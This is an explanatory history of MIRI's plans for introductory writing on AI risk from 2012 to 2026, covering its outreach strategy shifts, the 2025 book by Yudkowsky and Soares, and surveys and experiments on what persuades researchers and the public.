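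In 2013 MIRI gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks containing the first 17 chapters of a work of fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

### Optimal philanthropy and existential risk

In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote two short pieces about effective altruism, the new name for optimal philanthropy. *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, on LessWrong, sorted the movement's work into global poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and efforts to improve effective altruism itself. It was useful to newcomers but much less substantial than the proposed primer. *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, on MIRI's blog, had the narrower purpose of explaining why MIRI's own work belonged in the movement. MIRI estimated that a short analysis post like this took 5 to 25 hours of staff time, whereas Muehlhauser had allowed 80 hours for a primer. In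 2015 another organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, published *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, a much longer ebook of essays by several authors for the same readers.

Existential risk has the weakest match of the five topics. Muehlhauser's two reviews of 2013 list no general introduction to it for newcomers. Bostrom had written a short FAQ for the web, and in 2013 he published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 17-page article in the journal *Global Policy*. He argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk would be very valuable. On a conservative estimate, the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10⁸ lives in expectation. The article is clear and well referenced, but Bostrom wrote it for scholars and policymakers rather than newcomers.

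Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was longer still, and it concerned only one of the risks. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, described the book's subject as the future of AI and related technologies and the danger they may pose to civilisation. MIRI staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of the book in 2013.

The closest texts on each topic compare with the 2012 specification as follows:

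| Topic | Text | Length | Who was behind it | Link to the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Muehlhauser, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2012–13) | About 14,000 words | The institute | Model for the primers |
| AI risk | Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* (2014) | About 60 pages | MIRI commissioned it | Likely, from its date and working title |
| AI risk | *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) | 27 minutes' reading | Alexander, apparently on his own initiative | Same need only |
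| Friendly AI | *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2013–14) | 7 pages | Muehlhauser and Bostrom | Same need only |
| Rationality | *What is Rationality?* (2012) | Short web page | CFAR | Same need only |
| Optimal philanthropy | *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* (2013) | Blog post | Muehlhauser, for MIRI | Same need only |
| Existential risk | *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) | 17 pages | Bostrom | No matching primer; a scholarly article |

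## How MIRI turned away from introductory writing and returned to it, 2013 to 2026

Muehlhauser proposed the primers as the institute was preparing to do less outreach. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, offered to buy the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's review of its 2013 outreach, the institute provisionally decided to cut back on outreach if the sale went through. The sale closed in December, when CFAR was already developing the rationality training separately. In that month's newsletter, the Singularity Institute announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and set aside most of the proceeds for a Friendly AI team.

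### Why MIRI cut back in 2013

Muehlhauser explained the change in April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It argued that more outreach might not achieve much, and that Bostrom's institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were expanding their own outreach with a prestige MIRI could not match.

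MIRI classed explanatory papers separately as "expository research", Muehlhauser's term for organising and clearly explaining work that people could otherwise find only in conversation or in old mailing lists. It called its own papers of this kind "highly useful" because thousands of people read them on first visiting the website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month, not because academics found them in journals. This is close to what Muehlhauser had wanted the primers to do. Even so, MIRI decided not to invest much in such work in 2013. It doubted that more exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase" would add much to the existing material or to two forthcoming works, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy and a book by Bostrom.

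MIRI expected more from mathematics, partly because mathematicians could join in without first accepting its views on AI. It had an early success in November 2012, when four people at a week-long workshop devised a probabilistic logic that partly gets around Tarski's theorem, which states that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented within hours. Gowers evidently didn't need a primer to become interested, though one comment doesn't show whether leading mathematicians would read one. Each further workshop would cost about $5,000, the same as the cash cost of one primer.

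One reader thought MIRI's position was inconsistent. Muehlhauser agreed that it was crazy for Yudkowsky and Shulman to have so many ideas they had never written down, and MIRI complained in its strategy post that newcomers could not catch up because so little of the analysis had been written up clearly. Yet in the same post, MIRI doubted the value of more exposition. Muehlhauser replied that he had left out a qualification, and added the words "of the kind we can easily purchase". He had meant the very basic material, which he thought at least 20 people could write, some of them cheaply. The unwritten ideas were much harder to buy because more pay would not make Yudkowsky and Shulman write faster, and paying others to interview them had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself.

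This answer resolves the inconsistency but makes the 2012 proposal look weaker. In 2012 Muehlhauser said the main obstacle was finding good writers, but a year later he thought the basics were easy to commission and doubted they were worth commissioning. He may have had a higher standard in mind for the primers, but he counted Armstrong's ebook among the basics.

### What Muehlhauser learned from the results

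In an early 2014 review of the previous year's work, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which presents the case about AI itself, from indirect outreach, which presents ideas such as rationality or effective altruism that make the case easier to follow.

Muehlhauser saw few benefits from direct outreach. He and his colleagues had given talks at universities and technology companies to audiences that he guessed from memory were between 15 and 40 people. He knew of no specific benefit from these talks except keeping in touch with existing supporters. A talk to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit did bring in donations. Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area drew about 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI, but received no major press coverage. Muehlhauser blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the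 conclusion. A ten-page primer on AI risk would have faced the same difficulty.

Indirect writing seemed to work better. When someone first gave money or did useful research, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had become involved. The most common first contact was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, followed by the Sequences. He thought this was because Yudkowsky's early appeals about AI had attracted people interested in future technology, while the novel and the Sequences attracted people who wanted to reason better and were more likely to do something useful once they heard the case.

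That explanation is plausible, but his informal questioning can't establish it. He asked only people who had already helped, so he could not compare them with readers who never did. The novel may have come first simply because it had so many readers. People's first contact with MIRI also may not have been what convinced them. A donor might have discovered MIRI through the novel and decided to give after reading one of its explanatory papers. The busier people for whom Muehlhauser had proposed primers were also unlikely to appear in his sample, because the primers did not exist.

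Web traffic was no better as a measure of persuasion. MIRI's new site had 28,613 unique visitors a month, about twice as many as the old one, but that figure doesn't show what visitors understood or did afterwards. MIRI reported in a companion review of its research that its most-read piece of 2013, on when AI would arrive, had about 15,500 unique page views. That count left out PDF downloads, and the ranking favoured older pages. Sales at least recorded something readers did. Muehlhauser's review of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about AI risk, had about 8,500 page views in its first month and led to at least 20 purchases, or one known sale for every 425 views.

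In the research review, Muehlhauser also judged that exposition achieved more for the effort than new strategic research. MIRI and its Oxford collaborators had a large backlog of finished thinking that nobody had explained clearly, and explaining it took less work than producing and explaining something new. This was consistent with what he had written in 2013, because he wanted to write up the backlog rather than more basics. He called his judgements "subjective" and had no quantitative measure of impact. He proposed choosing topics by asking intelligent critics for their objections, writing something that answered them, and then going back to see which objections remained.

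These findings did not bring MIRI back to public outreach. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser proposed to reduce outreach further and leave most of it to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others. Their success had led AI researchers to start asking what the technical agenda was and what their students could do. MIRI had also found that newcomers struggled to contribute at its workshops without better tutorials. It still wanted introductory writing, but mainly to recruit researchers. It planned to write an overview of the agenda, give tutorials in several cities, and publish the Sequences as a book, since the people who had contributed most to its research had read them.

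### The return to the public

MIRI stayed mainly a research organisation for years. It moved to more engineering-heavy work in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led it, wrote that this work had "largely failed". In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked policy and communications above research. It now thought technical work very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI intended public explanation to make such an agreement possible.

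The reaction to AI in 2023 had encouraged MIRI. ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Many people with no background in the subject had responded more sensibly than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Muehlhauser had concluded ten years earlier that the inferential distance was too great for most audiences. That distance may have shrunk because people could now use capable AI themselves, not because anyone had found a better way to explain the risk.

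Muehlhauser had wanted introductory writing to reach potential donors and researchers, while MIRI now wanted it to influence policymakers and the public. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI's medium- and long-term advantage lay in research, and that the field most lacked technical arguments, ideally with empirical evidence, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She considered public communication using philosophical arguments less important.

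The largest product of the new strategy was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die. In its July newsletter, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI called the book its "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. People who ordered early could attend an online conversation between Soares and Tim Urban. Scott Alexander had recommended Urban's essay on AI for newcomers in 2016. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI offered reading groups discussion questions and help that might include free copies.

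The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) acknowledged that journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Clara Collier, reviewing it for *Asterisk* magazine, found it more accessible but less coherent than the authors' earlier writing.

MIRI thought it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Staff found their conversations with policymakers more productive than a year before, and some members of Congress had told them that the book had influenced their thinking. This is modest evidence, because politicians have reasons to be polite to an author's organisation and AI was in the news anyway. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. In the same fundraising post, MIRI described its main focus from 2000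 to about 2022 as technical research. That description omits the movement-building years in which Muehlhauser proposed the primers.

MIRI had meanwhile produced something closer to a primer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a free introduction to the extinction threat from AI, written independently of the book. Bensinger and colleagues thought it would stay useful because the book was long and cost money. It takes about 32 minutes to read, slightly longer than Alexander's FAQ. It makes five claims: AI will not stop at human ability, superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, building it would then be lethally dangerous, and a forceful enough policy response can prevent this. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), on the organisation's own site, also has a shorter version, *The Briefing*. The introduction has the same practical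 purpose as the primers, but Bensinger and colleagues don't trace it to the 2012 post.

### Tests of what persuades readers

Muehlhauser assumed in 2012 that short, engaging texts would win over people who could help. Few later studies tested a claim that specific, and most measured what people thought after reading or listening, not what they did afterward.

Vael Gates and Collin Burns studied an audience close to the one Muehlhauser had in mind. In 2022 they gave introductory materials to 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading conferences. Gates reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* that participants preferred texts for a machine-learning audience, which tended to be by machine-learning researchers, more technical and less philosophical. Posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked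 first. The sample was small, and according to a comment on the study, everyone read the same materials in the same order. The listed reading times add up to at least three and a half hours. So the study is better evidence of what researchers like than of what persuades them, and it dates from before most researchers had used a system like GPT-4. Still, it is a reason not to give computer science departments a primer by Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser, neither of whom was a machine-learning researcher.

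Researchers may also have lacked the basic ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he had emailed. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. This suggests that a good primer could still have been useful thirteen years after Muehlhauser's post. It does not suggest that one would change many minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

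The general public may need a different starting point. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, found that existential risk was the least effective theme across all demographic groups, and that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A campaign message, unlike a primer, has no room for an argument, so this result counts more against leading with extinction than against explaining it at length. The result matters less for Muehlhauser's plan, which needed a few capable recruits, than for MIRI's later aim of a broad public response.

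*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a full argument, though a spoken rather than a written one. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54.

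Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits the idea that an introduction works best on people who haven't heard the case, but the expert result comes from only two people. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker after listening for an hour. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already thought beforehand that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. Alexander's controlled experiment of 2016 remains the better test of written introductions.

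Quicker tests have produced larger numbers. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes on educational material. But asking people whether something has just made them more concerned invites them to say yes. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, got less clear results when it showed Americans written arguments for AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* called the first results "very confusing", and the group ended up running four rounds of what it described as a small and scrappy poll.

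### MIRI's introductions in 2026

MIRI wanted better evidence of its own. It advertised for an analyst to track which ideas were working and which confused people, and promised a year of "ambitious experimentation" (MIRI, 2025). It had the money for this work. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the December fundraiser raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, after which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's median projection for outreach spending in 2026 was $3.2 million, more than a hundred times the cash cost of all five primers.

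MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help other people use what it already had. But in May part of the communications team launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service. Mitch Howe, a former teacher on the team, gave the reasoning in *Against the AI framing multiverse*. In his experience, the pupils most likely to speak up in class were those who had done the reading, and he hoped the same was true of adults. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that the service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers who aren't thinking about extinction will become more willing to consider MIRI's view of it. This is close to what Muehlhauser had called indirect outreach, except that it uses news instead of rationality and Harry Potter.

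MIRI also wrote an FAQ for viewers of *The AI Doc* who were new to the subject. Two MIRI staff members appear in the documentary. By the end of June the book was available in seven languages besides English, with German and Mandarin editions expected later in the year. In the autumn MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies and suggested that people send one to a friend or relative, much as Tallinn had once shared *Facing the Singularity*.
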